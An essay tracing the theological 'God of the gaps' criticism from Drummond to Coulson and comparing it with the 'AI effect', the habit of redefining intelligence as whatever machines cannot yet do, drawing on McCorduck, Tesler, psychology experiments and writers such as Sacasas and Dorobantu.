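# "God of the gaps" and the habit of defining intelligence as whatever AI cannot yet do

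## What "God of the gaps" means and where it comes from

"Intelligence of the gaps" means defining intelligence as whatever machines cannot yet do, so that the definition shrinks as machines improve. The phrase is rare and has no known author. It adapts the older phrase "God of the gaps", a critical name for locating God only in what science has not explained. Theologians and religious scientists developed that criticism between the 1890s and the 1950s. A related term in arguments about computers is the "AI effect", the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

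### The argument and an example

In the theological argument, a believer credits God directly with something science cannot explain, and in time comes to rely on it as a reason for believing. Scientists then find a natural explanation. Because the believer had treated God and nature as rival explanations, he or she can no longer credit God with it and moves on to something still unexplained. Each time this happens, less is left to attribute to God. The belief always rests on people not knowing something, so such a believer has reason to dread discoveries.

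The origin of species is one example. In 1800 a naturalist could describe how well an eye suited its work but could not explain how it came to be that way. William Paley, an English clergyman, built a famous argument for a divine designer on how well living things are suited to their lives. Kojonen (2016) notes in *The God of the Gaps, Natural Theology, and Intelligent Design* that even the atheist biologist Richard Dawkins seems to allow that an atheist before Darwin had trouble avoiding Paley's conclusion.

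In 1859, Charles Darwin explained how living things could come to look designed. Offspring vary, some variations help their bearers survive and breed, and these accumulate over many generations. The physicist and theologian Ian Barbour, whom Simmons quotes in the encyclopedia entry *God of the Gaps*, judged that the God of the gaps was now "as unnecessary in biology after Darwin as it had been in physics after Laplace". Anyone whose belief rested on the separate creation of each species had to dispute Darwin's theory or turn to something else science had not explained, such as the origin of the first living cell or the human mind. Supporters of Intelligent Design, a movement which holds that some features of life show a designer's work, point to the bacterial flagellum, the rotating tail some bacteria use to swim. Holder (2009), in *Science and Religion in the Theology of Dietrich Bonhoeffer*,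 thinks this is a disastrous way to defend faith, because science may well explain the flagellum too.

Plenty of believers never had to retreat, because they had never taken up the position. Holder says that mainstream theology readily accommodated Darwin. Looking back a century later, Curnow says that the churchmen who did oppose Darwin were right to defend belief in a divine Creator but failed to see that this belief did not depend on the Church's reading of Genesis at the time.

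Barbour's mention of Laplace refers to an earlier case in astronomy. Isaac Newton derived the motions of the planets from his law of gravity, but he could not explain why the solar system stayed so stable and concluded that God must be keeping it stable. His contemporary Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz objected that such a God was forever correcting his own faulty workmanship. A century later, Pierre-Simon Laplace gave an account of the solar system that needed no such corrections. Holder contrasts Newton with Johannes Kepler, who had seen God in the mathematical laws he discovered. Laplace's account would not have threatened Kepler's view, because Kepler would have seen God in any further law too.

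### From Drummond to Coulson

The earliest of the main texts is *Lowell Lectures on the Ascent of Man*, based on lectures Henry Drummond gave in 1893. Drummond was a Scottish evangelist and naturalist who wanted to reconcile Christianity with evolution. In the tenth chapter, *Involution*, he describes "reverent minds" who search nature and the books of science for "gaps which they will fill up with God", and asks, "As if God lived in gaps?" He says they care about what science cannot explain and tremble whenever it explains something more. He thinks they assume that known things are natural and unknown things are divine, "as if our ignorance of a thing were the stamp of its divinity".

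The argument depends largely on that assumption, because the growth of science shrinks God's domain only if explaining a thing removes God from it. Drummond complained that his fellow believers had conceded the assumption without noticing.

Kojonen knows of no earlier use of this terminology in English. Friedrich Nietzsche had used similar language in German in the 1880s, but as a critic of Christianity. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, he describes priests filling every gap with a delusion, "their stopgap, which they called God". Drummond doesn't use the exact phrase "God of the gaps" in the passage. Ernest Barnes, a mathematician who became Bishop of Birmingham, used it in print in 1933.

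Barnes had been the Gifford Lecturer at Aberdeen from 1927 to 1929. The Gifford Archives' summary of *Scientific Theory and Religion* describes twenty lectures that run from geometry and relativity through the fossil record to the case for belief in God, and that also discuss how much the gaps in scientific knowledge matter. The phrase appears where Barnes (1933) asks whether God must be brought in to start the universe, for instance by setting off the "cosmic firework" imagined by Georges Lemaître, the priest and physicist behind what became the Big Bang theory. Lemaître began proposing this idea in 1931, so Barnes probably wrote the passage for the book rather than the lectures. Barnes was unwilling to bring God in this way. People had looked for God at the creation of their own species, or at the first appearance of life or mind, and so, he wrote, "They have made him God of the gaps in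 human knowledge." He was no more satisfied with a "God of the trigger", who merely starts the process.

The most quoted version is in a letter that Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German Lutheran theologian, wrote from prison to his friend Eberhard Bethge on 29 May 1944. The Nazi regime had held him since April 1943. *Dietrich Bonhoeffer and Religionless Christianity* (2020) excerpts the letter. Bonhoeffer was reading *The World-View of Physics* by the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, which had made clear to him how wrong it was to use God as a "stop-gap for the incompleteness of our knowledge". He reasoned that the frontiers of knowledge were bound to move outward, so a God placed beyond them would be "continually in retreat". Nietzsche had used the same German word for stop-gap, *Lückenbüßer*.

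Bonhoeffer applied the point beyond physics. In an earlier letter he complained that religious people speak of God when human knowledge ends or human strength fails, using God as a *deus ex machina*. The term comes from Greek theatre, where, as Simmons explains, a crane lowered an actor playing a god onto the stage to resolve a tangled plot. In a letter of June 1944 he turned to Christian writers who had surrendered every question of science, art and ethics and kept only the "ultimate questions" of death and guilt, for which people supposedly still needed God. Bonhoeffer asked what would happen if people one day answered those without God as well, and he suspected that they already did. He also had a moral objection that didn't depend on the progress of science. He thought that telling contented people they are secretly in despair, so that they will turn to God, exploits their weakness.

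Charles Coulson, a Methodist and a professor of mathematics at Oxford, brought the idea to a wide audience. The Bodleian Archives' catalogue *Science and religion, 1954-1972* records that he lectured on science and belief at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in April 1954. The lectures became *Science and Christian Belief* in 1955. He wrote that there is no God of the gaps to take over where science fails, because "gaps of this sort have the unpreventable habit of shrinking".

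Coulson did not coin the phrase, though reference works often credit him with it. Barnes had printed it twenty-two years earlier. In a 2006 article in the journal *Theology*, A. Hough argued that Coulson's use of the words without reference or explanation supported his authorship, but it fits at least as well with Coulson expecting his audience to know them already. Holder says, more accurately, that Coulson popularised the terminology. There is little reason to credit Barnes with coining it either, because he used the phrase just as casually and may well have been echoing someone else.

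### Two faults under one name

The phrase covers two mistakes, and a person can make either without the other.

In one sense, "God of the gaps" is an argument from ignorance, which moves from "nobody can explain this by natural causes" to "God must have done it". The inference is bad because a natural explanation may exist even if nobody has found it. Kojonen finds a nearly pure example in *Big Daddy*, a widely distributed American comic-book tract against evolution. Its hero points out that the protons in an atomic nucleus repel one another and concludes that Christ must be holding the atom together. According to physicists, the strong nuclear force holds the nucleus together. But even a reader who had never heard of that force could have replied that natural forces often balance each other, as when lift offsets an aeroplane's weight.

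Such pure cases are less common than the accusation. Kojonen searched the Intelligent Design literature and found no major author who argued from the present lack of natural explanations alone. These authors claim to have positive evidence, a pattern in living things of the kind that minds produce. Their critics think the evidence is poor, but that is an objection to the premise and doesn't show that the inference is fallacious. A milder form of the charge seems to apply to more arguments. It is only that the believer has invoked God too early, when the past record of science gives good reason to wait. That record is strong evidence that scientists will solve a puzzle if it closely resembles ones they have already solved, but weak evidence if it is quite unlike them. The philosopher Robert Larmer goes further and defends some arguments from gaps outright.

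The other mistake is to choose a bad place for something one values, and it requires no inference. Someone may believe in God for reasons unconnected with science, such as upbringing or religious experience, and still picture God as acting mainly where natural causes don't explain what happens. This person has committed no fallacy, but each discovery seems to leave God with less to do.

Drummond argued that placing God in the gaps would be a mistake even if science stopped filling them. If science fills the gaps, God has no place left. If it never does, God is present only in the disorderly parts of the world and absent from the rest: "If God appears periodically, He disappears periodically." In his view, the basic mistake is assigning God only a part of nature, and the shrinking of that part is a symptom. Simmons argues similarly in terms of causes. Science deals with how a thing comes about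 and theology with its origin and purpose, so offering God as an answer to the first kind of question is a category mistake.

A person can rely on a gap in scientific knowledge without arguing from ignorance, and Paley arguably did. He had a real pattern to account for and no rival explanation in sight, but he rested much of his case for God on features of living things that biologists would soon explain. Conversely, a believer can argue badly from some present mystery to God while holding that God is equally at work in everything science has explained.

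The distinction matters for intelligence because a person who defines it as the human abilities that machines lack may not be inferring anything from ignorance. The theologians' argument still calls that definition into question, because it ties something people prize to a set of abilities that shrinks as engineers improve machines.

### What the theologians proposed instead

Although atheists have since taken up the phrase, these four were believers correcting other believers. They thought the retreat counted against a habit of their own side, not against God, and each wanted to give God a place that science could not take away.

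Drummond argued instead for a God who is present in all of nature and creates through evolution. He called this idea "infinitely grander than the occasional wonder-worker" of older theology, and held that a flower is no less a miracle because it grew. Barnes also found "thought and plan and power" throughout nature, and saw God behind it as creator. Bonhoeffer wanted people to find God "in what we know, not in what we don't know", and at the centre of life, in health and activity as much as in sickness and death. He preferred to leave unsolved problems unsolved. He based his view on the revelation of God in Jesus Christ, who he believed had not come to answer our open questions.

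Coulson thought that either God is in the whole of nature, with no gaps, or God is not there at all. "All life is sacramental", he wrote in the same book, meaning that ordinary natural things can have a holy significance. In a 1958 lecture that Holder quotes, he told scientists who reach the edge of the known not to rejoice at having found God there but "to become better scientists" and think harder until they had a model that fitted. He was still preaching against the God of the gaps in about 1973, when a scientist turned theologian heard him in a college chapel. The theologian recalls in the Faraday Institute's *Making Sense of Reality* that a ten-minute talk afterwards settled his fears about faith and science.

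The advice is hard to follow, and Drummond himself did not always manage it. Later in the chapter that mocks people who search for gaps, he says that chemists found affinity, the tendency of certain substances to combine, "utterly unfathomable in itself", and he treats this as a barrier to any materialist reading of the world. Within forty years physicists had explained the chemical bond by quantum mechanics. Coulson spent much of his scientific career studying chemical bonds.

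New discoveries don't threaten belief in a God who is equally present in every natural process, but no particular fact about nature points to such a God either. William Dembski, a leading advocate of Intelligent Design, raises this objection against Christians who accept evolution. In a passage that Kojonen quotes, he calls their God "a master of stealth" whose design one can recognise only "through the eyes of faith". Kojonen rightly replies that many of these Christians do see evidence of design in the laws of physics, though this may only move the dispute from biology to physics. Bonhoeffer would hardly have minded Dembski's complaint, since he had not been looking to biology for evidence.

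## The AI effect: how achieved abilities stop counting as intelligence

Pamela McCorduck gave the classic description of the AI effect in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of artificial intelligence. Each time somebody worked out how to make a computer do something, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Krašovec (2025) argues in *The AI effect today* that critics decide a task needs no real intelligence only after a machine has done it, so their standard seems to be whatever machines can't do at the time.

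Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who later worked at the research centre Xerox PARC, had expressed the same idea in one sentence around 1970. Most people know it from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where it appears as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" and is called Tesler's theorem. Tesler says in his *CV* that this is a misquotation. He remembers saying "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

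The popular version describes AI as a field whose researchers work on unsolved problems, and someone can accept that and still think a checkers program is intelligent. Others were already describing AI in much the same way. According to a University at Buffalo list of definitions, Donald Michie reported in 1971 that Bertram Raphael treated "AI" as a label for problems that nobody could yet get a computer to solve properly.

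Tesler's own version defines intelligence as whatever machines haven't done. By that definition, checkers stopped requiring intelligence on the day a program played it well, and no program can ever be intelligent. Tesler didn't believe this himself. He was describing people who "define humanity partly by our allegedly unique intelligence" and so need another name for anything a machine or an animal proves able to do.

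Tesler wrote this account long after the event, and people tend to improve a remark when they recall it. *Quote: As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, a chronology of such sayings posted to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, has nothing from Tesler before Hofstadter's book. But Hofstadter introduces the theorem by observing that once someone has programmed a mental function, people soon stop regarding it as an essential part of "real thinking". That observation is about intelligence, so it fits the wording Tesler remembered better than the wording Hofstadter printed.

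### Three processes under one name

Writers use "AI effect" for at least three different things, and only some of them involve a change in what anyone means by intelligence.

People may stop counting an ability as intelligence simply because a machine has acquired it. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved with practice, and in 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong human player. A critic could dismiss the win without knowing anything about the program, by reasoning that machines can't think, this machine plays checkers, and so playing checkers takes no thought. The argument is valid, but anyone who reasons this way will never find evidence against the first premise, because they will conclude that whatever a machine achieves takes no thought. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives a later example.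 After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess "suddenly became less important in the intelligence discussion". Chess is a less clear example of this reasoning than checkers, though, because critics also objected to how Deep Blue played, saying that it won by brute force, searching through enormous numbers of positions.

That objection belongs to a different process, in which people stop calling something intelligent because they have learned how it works. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Two people might disagree about the same object because one had found out the rules of its behaviour. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he added that once we can see cause and effect at work in the brain, we are inclined to call it "unimaginative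 donkey-work" rather than thinking. He said one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, more or less accepted that definition. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he compared intelligence to "the unexplored regions of Africa", which disappear as people explore them. He thought the word's meaning should keep changing as psychologists learned more. Rodney Brooks, who directed the AI laboratory at MIT, complained to *Wired* in 2002 that whenever researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people say it is "just a computation".

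In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a description of ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements back into questions. If a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come to the session, ELIZA would ask whether he had. Weizenbaum wrote in his introduction that a program's magic crumbles once someone explains plainly enough how it works. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curiosities. Weizenbaum hoped his description would make readers do the same with ELIZA.

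They would have been right to, because ELIZA's tricks really were shallow. The trouble comes from the general assumption that a process can't be thinking if someone can explain it step by step. It is the assumption Drummond found in his fellow believers, applied to minds instead of nature. Anyone who holds it consistently must accept that a complete science of the brain would show that people don't think.

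The two processes are hard to tell apart for a program like ELIZA, since whoever built it also understood it. They are easier to separate for large language models, because engineers know how they trained such a model but usually can't explain the steps it takes to reach a particular answer. On the definition that tempted Turing in 1952, that ought to count in the model's favour, yet people still dismiss these systems. In *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*, the journalist Lee Simmons (2023) quotes the Stanford psychologist Benoît Monin on the common response to each advance, that it isn't real intelligence but "just mimicry and pattern matching". Monin replies that people learn by imitation too. Those who give this response name a type of process without explaining how the system solved the problem, so understanding can hardly be their whole reason for dismissing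 it.

In the remaining process, a technique leaves the field of AI and loses the label. Getting a computer to read printed text was once a central research problem. In 1976 Ray Kurzweil presented a machine that scanned printed pages and read them aloud to blind people. Text recognition later became an ordinary feature of scanners and phones, and few users think of it as AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, told CNN in 2006 that AI techniques tend to lose the label once they become useful and common enough. McCorduck called the result an "odd paradox", because other fields absorb the successes, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems.

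There is little evidence that John McCarthy, who named the field, made the complaint often credited to him that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. According to the *Quote* chronology, the earliest known attribution is by the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer in October 2011, after McCarthy's death.

A technique can stop being called AI without anyone changing their mind about what intelligence is. During the "AI winters", when funding for the field collapsed, some researchers avoided the term because it had a bad reputation. Companies now have the opposite incentive and apply it freely to their products. Because use of the label depends so much on money and fashion, changes in its use are poor evidence of what people think intelligence is.

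### A research agenda is not a definition of intelligence

Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook defined AI as research into getting computers to do whatever people are, "at the moment", better at. This can look like an explicit statement of the AI effect. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that the definition is human-centred and tied to a moment in time, because it depends on which tasks people still do best.

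Ng is looking for a definition of intelligence that would apply equally to people, animals and machines. Rich's would certainly fail as one, because it would be a remainder definition, one that subtracts the abilities machines have from those humans have. But Rich was defining a field of study. A medical researcher might describe her subject as the diseases that doctors can't yet cure. When somebody cures one, she moves on to another without concluding that the first was never a disease. In the same way, under Rich's definition, checkers stops being a problem for AI researchers once computers play it better than people do, but it doesn't follow that playing checkers never took intelligence.

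People easily confuse what counts as AI with what counts as intelligence because the field has the word "intelligence" in its name. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) asks whether a system counts as AI if it can do something that previously only people could do, or only if it can do anything that people can. She declines to define the term and starts by observing that it names a research field. The popular version of Tesler's theorem can cause the same confusion, because readers can take it as a joke about how researchers choose their problems or as an accusation against people who keep redefining the mind, though Tesler meant only the accusation.

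### Self-awareness and the ELIZA effect

People also make the opposite mistake. Many of ELIZA's users confided in it and credited it with understanding, and Weizenbaum was alarmed that such a simple program could have this effect on "quite normal people". The tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than is there became known as the ELIZA effect. Hofstadter's example is a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" at the end of a transaction, which a naive customer might mistake for gratitude.

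Krašovec, who teaches at the University of Ljubljana, thinks both mistakes have the same cause. People experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they struggle to imagine one without the other. They also project awareness onto almost anything, including puppets and cartoon characters. This is harmless as long as they know they are pretending. An audience can enjoy a puppet's feelings because nobody seriously thinks it has a mind, and Krašovec believes ELIZA's users were in much the same position.

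People tend to link intelligence with awareness, so admitting that a capable machine is intelligent pushes them towards believing that it is aware. They are quite sure that it isn't, and Krašovec argues that they resolve the conflict by denying that it is intelligent. He considers this a mistake in logic, because a thing may be intelligent without being self-aware. He defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous decisions that are based on sensing an environment and are effective in it. This definition includes programs that learn from data but excludes older programs that applied preset rules.

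Krašovec's account fits some reactions to recent systems but does not fit the earlier history well. He says that the AI effect was relatively rare while AI was weak and became common as AI improved. Yet he takes his main description of it from McCorduck, who was writing in the 1970s about critics of early programs. Most of those programs followed preset rules and so were not intelligent by his own definition. Nobody was likely to mistake them for conscious beings, so their critics lacked the motive he attributes to them.

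Some experimental evidence supports the general idea that people expect something with one human quality to have others. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, gave 331 people in Britain one of two texts, which described AI either as likely to become far more intelligent than any human or as never going to match human intelligence. People who read the first text also expected future AI to be more moral, by about half a standard deviation, though neither group expected it to be as moral as the average person. The study measured expectations about morality, not self-awareness, so it supports Krašovec only indirectly.

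Other evidence suggests that the link is looser than Krašovec thinks. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, report a preliminary survey in China in which people credited robots with more capacity to think and act than to feel. People who can rate the two separately don't seem to need to deny one to avoid granting the other. Even if Krašovec is right about why people deny that machines are intelligent, those people could still be correct, so he would need a separate argument that his definition of intelligence is better than theirs.

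### What the experiments measured

The best-known experiments are by Erik Santoro and Monin, who published five studies with 5,111 participants in 2023. They became interested when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. Santoro told Lee Simmons that people discussing such milestones often seemed defensive and would turn to what AI still couldn't do. The two psychologists drew on social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group partly by contrast with others. They wondered whether people were starting to treat AI as a rival group.

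They began with a list of twenty human attributes. Ten were things AI could also do, such as computing, using logic and language, remembering, and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality, holding beliefs, being moral or spiritual, feeling love, and having a sense of humour. To check the division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Respondents rated humans more capable on all twenty, but only narrowly on the shared attributes and by a wide margin on the distinctive ones.

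In the main experiment, half of the roughly 800 participants read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the rest read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin called this the "AI effect", borrowing the older term.

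Reading about trees differs from reading about AI in several ways, so the researchers ran further studies to test other explanations. One was that describing any non-human thing in human terms would produce the same result. Another was that participants had guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. In the last study, the researchers only mentioned that AI was advancing. Monin says the distinctive attributes gained importance every time.

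The psychologists had also predicted that people would downgrade the shared attributes, but people who had just read about AI's progress considered logic and language just as essential to being human as everyone else did. The ratings don't support Simmons's claim that people's sense of human nature "narrowed", because participants gave more weight to some attributes without giving less to the others. Logic became less important only relative to the attributes whose ratings rose.

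This is quite different from the habit that McCorduck and Tesler described. Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human, and a person can think love is essential to being human without thinking it is a form of intelligence. Their result is evidence for a mild version of the "human of the gaps", in which people treat what machines cannot yet do as essential to being human, but it provides little evidence about the "intelligence of the gaps".

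The studies are also old for this subject. In an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened. People would probably also divide the twenty attributes differently now, since a chatbot can make jokes and keep up a fairly consistent personality.

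Xu and colleagues found the downgrading that Santoro and Monin had expected. They ran three experiments with 920 people in China. In the first, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, meaning the capacity to think and act. Another read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who had read about capable robots, 5.01 in the control group and 5.20 among those who had read about primitive ones. The capable-robot group differed from each of the others by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

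A second experiment gave a similar result for agency, but ratings of feelings, desires and personality did not change, staying above 6 in both groups. So these participants lowered their ratings of the threatened abilities but not of the distinctively human ones, the reverse of what Santoro and Monin had found.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies concentrated on abilities people had long expected machines to have, such as computation and detecting sounds, whose perceived importance may already have been too low to fall much further. They add that everyone in their second experiment had read about some kind of robot, which may have kept the ratings of feelings high in both groups. The first suggestion can only be a partial explanation, because Santoro and Monin's list also included language, logic and communication.

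The wording of the questions may matter more. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an ability is to being human, while Xu and colleagues asked whether it is more essential for humans or for robots. Someone who has just read that ChatGPT plans and communicates well may move towards the robot end of the second scale because these abilities now seem central to robots, even if they still seem just as important to people. That scale can't distinguish this change from a belief that the abilities have become less essential to humans.

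The evidence also only partly supports the researchers' explanation for the shift, which is that people downgrade agency because capable robots threaten their sense that humans are distinct. In the second experiment, participants who read about capable robots reported feeling this threat more strongly, but it accounted for only about a fifth of the change in their ratings. In the third, the researchers varied the threat directly by telling some people that robots' behaviour showed humanlike agency and others that it did not. The two groups' ratings of the importance of agency differed by 0.21 points on the seven-point scale.

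*AI-induced dehumanization* reports experiments in which participants who encountered humanlike machines came to see actual people as less human and became more willing to treat them badly. The effect was weaker when the machine had abilities no human could have, or when participants saw it as merely clever. Regarding a machine as merely clever may therefore leave people's view of one another largely intact.

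None of these researchers asked people what counts as intelligence, so the evidence for Tesler's version of the theorem is still mainly anecdotal. A simple experiment could test it directly. Researchers could ask people whether an unfamiliar task takes intelligence, show half of them a machine doing it, and then ask everyone again. If they also explained the program to only some of those who saw the machine, they could find out whether people stop thinking the task takes intelligence because a machine can do it or because they now know how it is done.

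## Who compares this with God of the gaps, and what they argue

The comparison with God of the gaps is easier to find than the phrase "intelligence of the gaps", and the clearest examples are about humanity rather than intelligence. L. M. Sacasas, a Christian writer on technology, uses the phrase "human of the gaps". Rieck's blog post on the arrival of language models is titled *Human in the Gaps*.

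Other writers on AI use "God of the gaps" in its original sense, to talk about God. Reed, in *Gaps in Our Understanding*, tells a version of Tesler's theorem as a joke and brings up God of the gaps a few paragraphs later, but doesn't connect the two. Reed, a professor of religion, is writing about people on Twitter who say they have been "blessed by the algorithm", a habit studied by his colleague Beth Singler. Uber drivers and YouTubers depend on a company's software for their income but can't see how it makes decisions, and Reed thinks this mix of mystery and power leads people to use religious language. Good Faith Media's *gods of the Gaps* warns against a God who hides in unsolved problems, and then describes a technological "god" that people seek in whatever technology has not yet achieved. Followers of that god want the gap to close, whereas Drummond's "reverent minds" dreaded its closing.

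### Defining intelligence by subtraction

The comparison can serve as an argument against AI sceptics. If someone's definition of intelligence shrinks whenever a machine succeeds, that definition can't show that machines lack intelligence. McCorduck and Tesler complained of the habit without mentioning theology. Samuel Arbesman, a scientist who writes a newsletter about technology, does make the connection, using an example from Brian Christian's book *The Most Human Human* (2011). Hofstadter, who had made Tesler's theorem famous in 1979, had believed that chess demanded subtle intelligence. After Deep Blue first played Kasparov in 1996, he said that he "used to think chess required thought" but now realised it didn't. Arbesman says Hofstadter moved the goalposts, and compares this with the God of the gaps, whom the progress of science defines "into nonexistence".

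Arbesman doesn't work through the logic, but a simple example illustrates it. Suppose intelligence consists of the human abilities that machines lack, and a woman born in 1940 can do five things throughout her adult life: add up a bill, play good checkers, play good chess, write a passable poem and bring up a child. When she is twenty, machines can already add, so her intelligence consists of the other four abilities. Checkers programs reduce it to three and chess programs to two. Once language models can write passable poems, only bringing up a child remains. By that definition, she has lost most of her intelligence even though she can still do everything she could do before.

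If intelligence is whatever AI cannot yet do, then intelligence at time t is H minus M(t), where H is the set of human abilities and M(t) is the set of abilities machines have at time t. Machines never have any ability in that set, because each ability leaves it as soon as machines acquire it. "Machines are not intelligent" is therefore always true, even when machines can do everything people can. The set is then empty, so people aren't intelligent under this definition either.

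Defining intelligence this way has other odd results. If every computer broke down tomorrow, she would regain the intelligence she had lost. She would already have lost the last of it if a company had secretly built a machine that could bring up a child, even if no one outside the company knew.

If "intelligence" means whatever machines can't do, someone who says that machines aren't intelligent has told us nothing about what any machine can do. But listeners usually take it as an ordinary factual claim, and the speaker may too. A translator might reason that her job is safe because translation takes intelligence and machines aren't intelligent. It is guaranteed that machines aren't intelligent only under that definition. But under that definition, translation takes intelligence only if machines can't translate, which is what she wanted to show.

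The problem comes from repeatedly removing whatever machines learn to do from the definition of intelligence. Someone in 1950 could have listed the abilities machines lacked and kept that list as the standard. Chess would have been on it, so a machine that later played good chess would have had one of the listed abilities. The list might have been a poor one, but a machine could have met the standard.

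Few sceptics would accept a definition of intelligence as whatever AI cannot yet do. Their critics infer that they hold it because sceptics' claims have been revised repeatedly, and this inference is the weakest part of the argument. McCorduck's "chorus of critics" may have had different members each time. If one person in 1970 says that chess takes thought and another in 2000 says that it doesn't, neither has changed their view. Hofstadter is better evidence because he did change his own mind, but a single change doesn't establish a habit.

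The argument also doesn't apply to people who claim a permanent limit, as Marks does in *Non-Computable You: What You Do That Artificial Intelligence Never Will* (2022). "Never" is a riskier claim than "not yet", because Marks would be wrong if a machine acquired an ability he had named. He would be relying on a remainder definition only if he then replaced that ability with another and carried on as before. The book therefore need not be a gaps argument, even though its publisher is the press of the Discovery Institute, the main organisation behind Intelligent Design.

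### What people value about being human

Sacasas instead criticizes people who look for the essence of the human being in what a machine can't yet do, whether that is physical skill, cognitive ability or creativity. In a passage that David Walbert quoted on his website in April 2026, Sacasas calls this a "human of the gaps" model and says it is misguided, "just as it was when it was applied to God".

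Someone can accept this without thinking that any machine is intelligent. For example, a clerk whose sense of worth came from being quicker at sums than any machine would have lost it to the pocket calculator in the 1970s, even if nobody believed that the calculator could think. Sacasas himself doesn't think any machine is intelligent. In a 2023 Plough podcast, he said that chatbots are not conscious and that they predict words without anything like an understanding of what is being said.

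Sacasas believes that people have something machines lack, but that this difference is the wrong place to look for what makes them human. These beliefs are consistent, because if he turned out to be wrong about chatbots, he would have to change his view of chatbots but not of people.

His newsletter, The Convivial Society, suggests he would replace the gaps with an account of what it is good for people to do, whether or not a machine can do it better. In one example, he spent a couple of hours with a credit card company's customer service, dealing first with an automated system and then with employees who behaved much like one, before he reached someone who took responsibility for his problem. Better software might have solved the problem sooner, but it wouldn't have given him what he valued, which was "to be acknowledged as a person by a person".

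In the same essay, Sacasas makes the weaker point that AI replaces people most easily in work that was already formulaic, such as box-checking and thoughtless writing. He may be right about these examples, since office workers complained about them long before chatbots existed. But the point could easily become an example of the AI effect, so it is convincing only for tasks that people called mechanical before a machine could do them.

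Arbesman suggests asking what is "quintessential" to human beings, meaning the features of our humanity that we care about most, instead of what is unique to us. He thinks claims to uniqueness were doubtful even before computers. Christian's book reports a joke by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert that every psychologist must someday complete the sentence "The human being is the only animal that…". Proposed answers have included tool use, language and the passing on of culture, but Arbesman says other animals turned out to have each of them. Machines now challenge human uniqueness too. He argues that an ability doesn't matter less because others share it. AI can write poetry, but so can plenty of people, and that never stopped anyone from caring about writing it. A person's quintessence might be gardening, playing chess or spending time with family.

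This works well for people who do something for its own sake, but less well for those who care about being the best. The Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later and said that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. Arbesman lets each person decide what is quintessential, so he can't tell Lee that he chose wrongly. He also can't rule out someone choosing whatever machines happen to be bad at. Santoro and Monin's participants moved roughly in that direction after reading about AI. Arbesman could only warn people who choose this way that they may have to choose again if machines improve.

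Susannah Black Roberts, a host of the Plough podcast, proposed a "stay human movement" whose members would keep writing essays and making art even if machines could do these things as well or better. Sacasas agreed to join. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) makes the related complaint that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what matters most about being human. Anyone who calls a machine superhuman because it beats people at a set of tasks assumes that being human is mainly about performing tasks.

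### The image of God

Theologians faced a version of this problem before computers existed. Genesis says that God made human beings in his image but hardly explains what that means. *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions* (Dorobantu, 2022) says that for centuries people took the image to be the intellect, or some part of it such as reason or language, because this seemed to separate humans from animals. Then Darwin showed that humans and animals were more alike than people had thought, and that most of the abilities that set humans apart had evolved naturally. Machines are now acquiring some of those abilities. Dorobantu quotes the mathematician John Puddefoot, who asked in 1996 what would remain of the "uniquely human" when computer scientists "have done their worst".

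That is the worry behind the "human of the gaps", though Dorobantu doesn't use the phrase "God of the gaps". He welcomes the comparison with machines much more than Sacasas does. After Darwin, theologians produced so many attractive interpretations of the image of God that biblical arguments can't settle which is right. Comparing humans with animals doesn't help much either, because humans look distinctive under nearly every interpretation. Dorobantu hopes that the successes and failures of AI can rule some of them out.

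If theologians drop an interpretation each time a machine satisfies it, they will end up defining the image of God as whatever machines still lack. Dorobantu would presumably answer that Darwin's challenge produced better theology and not just a smaller claim. This seems right as long as the new interpretation has some merit besides the fact that no machine has satisfied it yet. Otherwise, it is in the same position as the woman's one remaining ability.

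Better machines would threaten the views of some theologians he discusses more than others. They would not threaten the view of Anne Foerst, who worked alongside the engineers building the humanoid robot Cog at MIT. She thinks the image of God is a calling to care for the world and that a sufficiently intelligent robot could take it up too, so she gives up any claim that the image sets humans apart. Noreen Herzfeld finds the image in relationship, and also holds that AI will never be capable of an authentic one. A machine that proved to be a real friend would refute her prediction about AI, but it would not refute her account of the image if the image lies in God's relationship with people.

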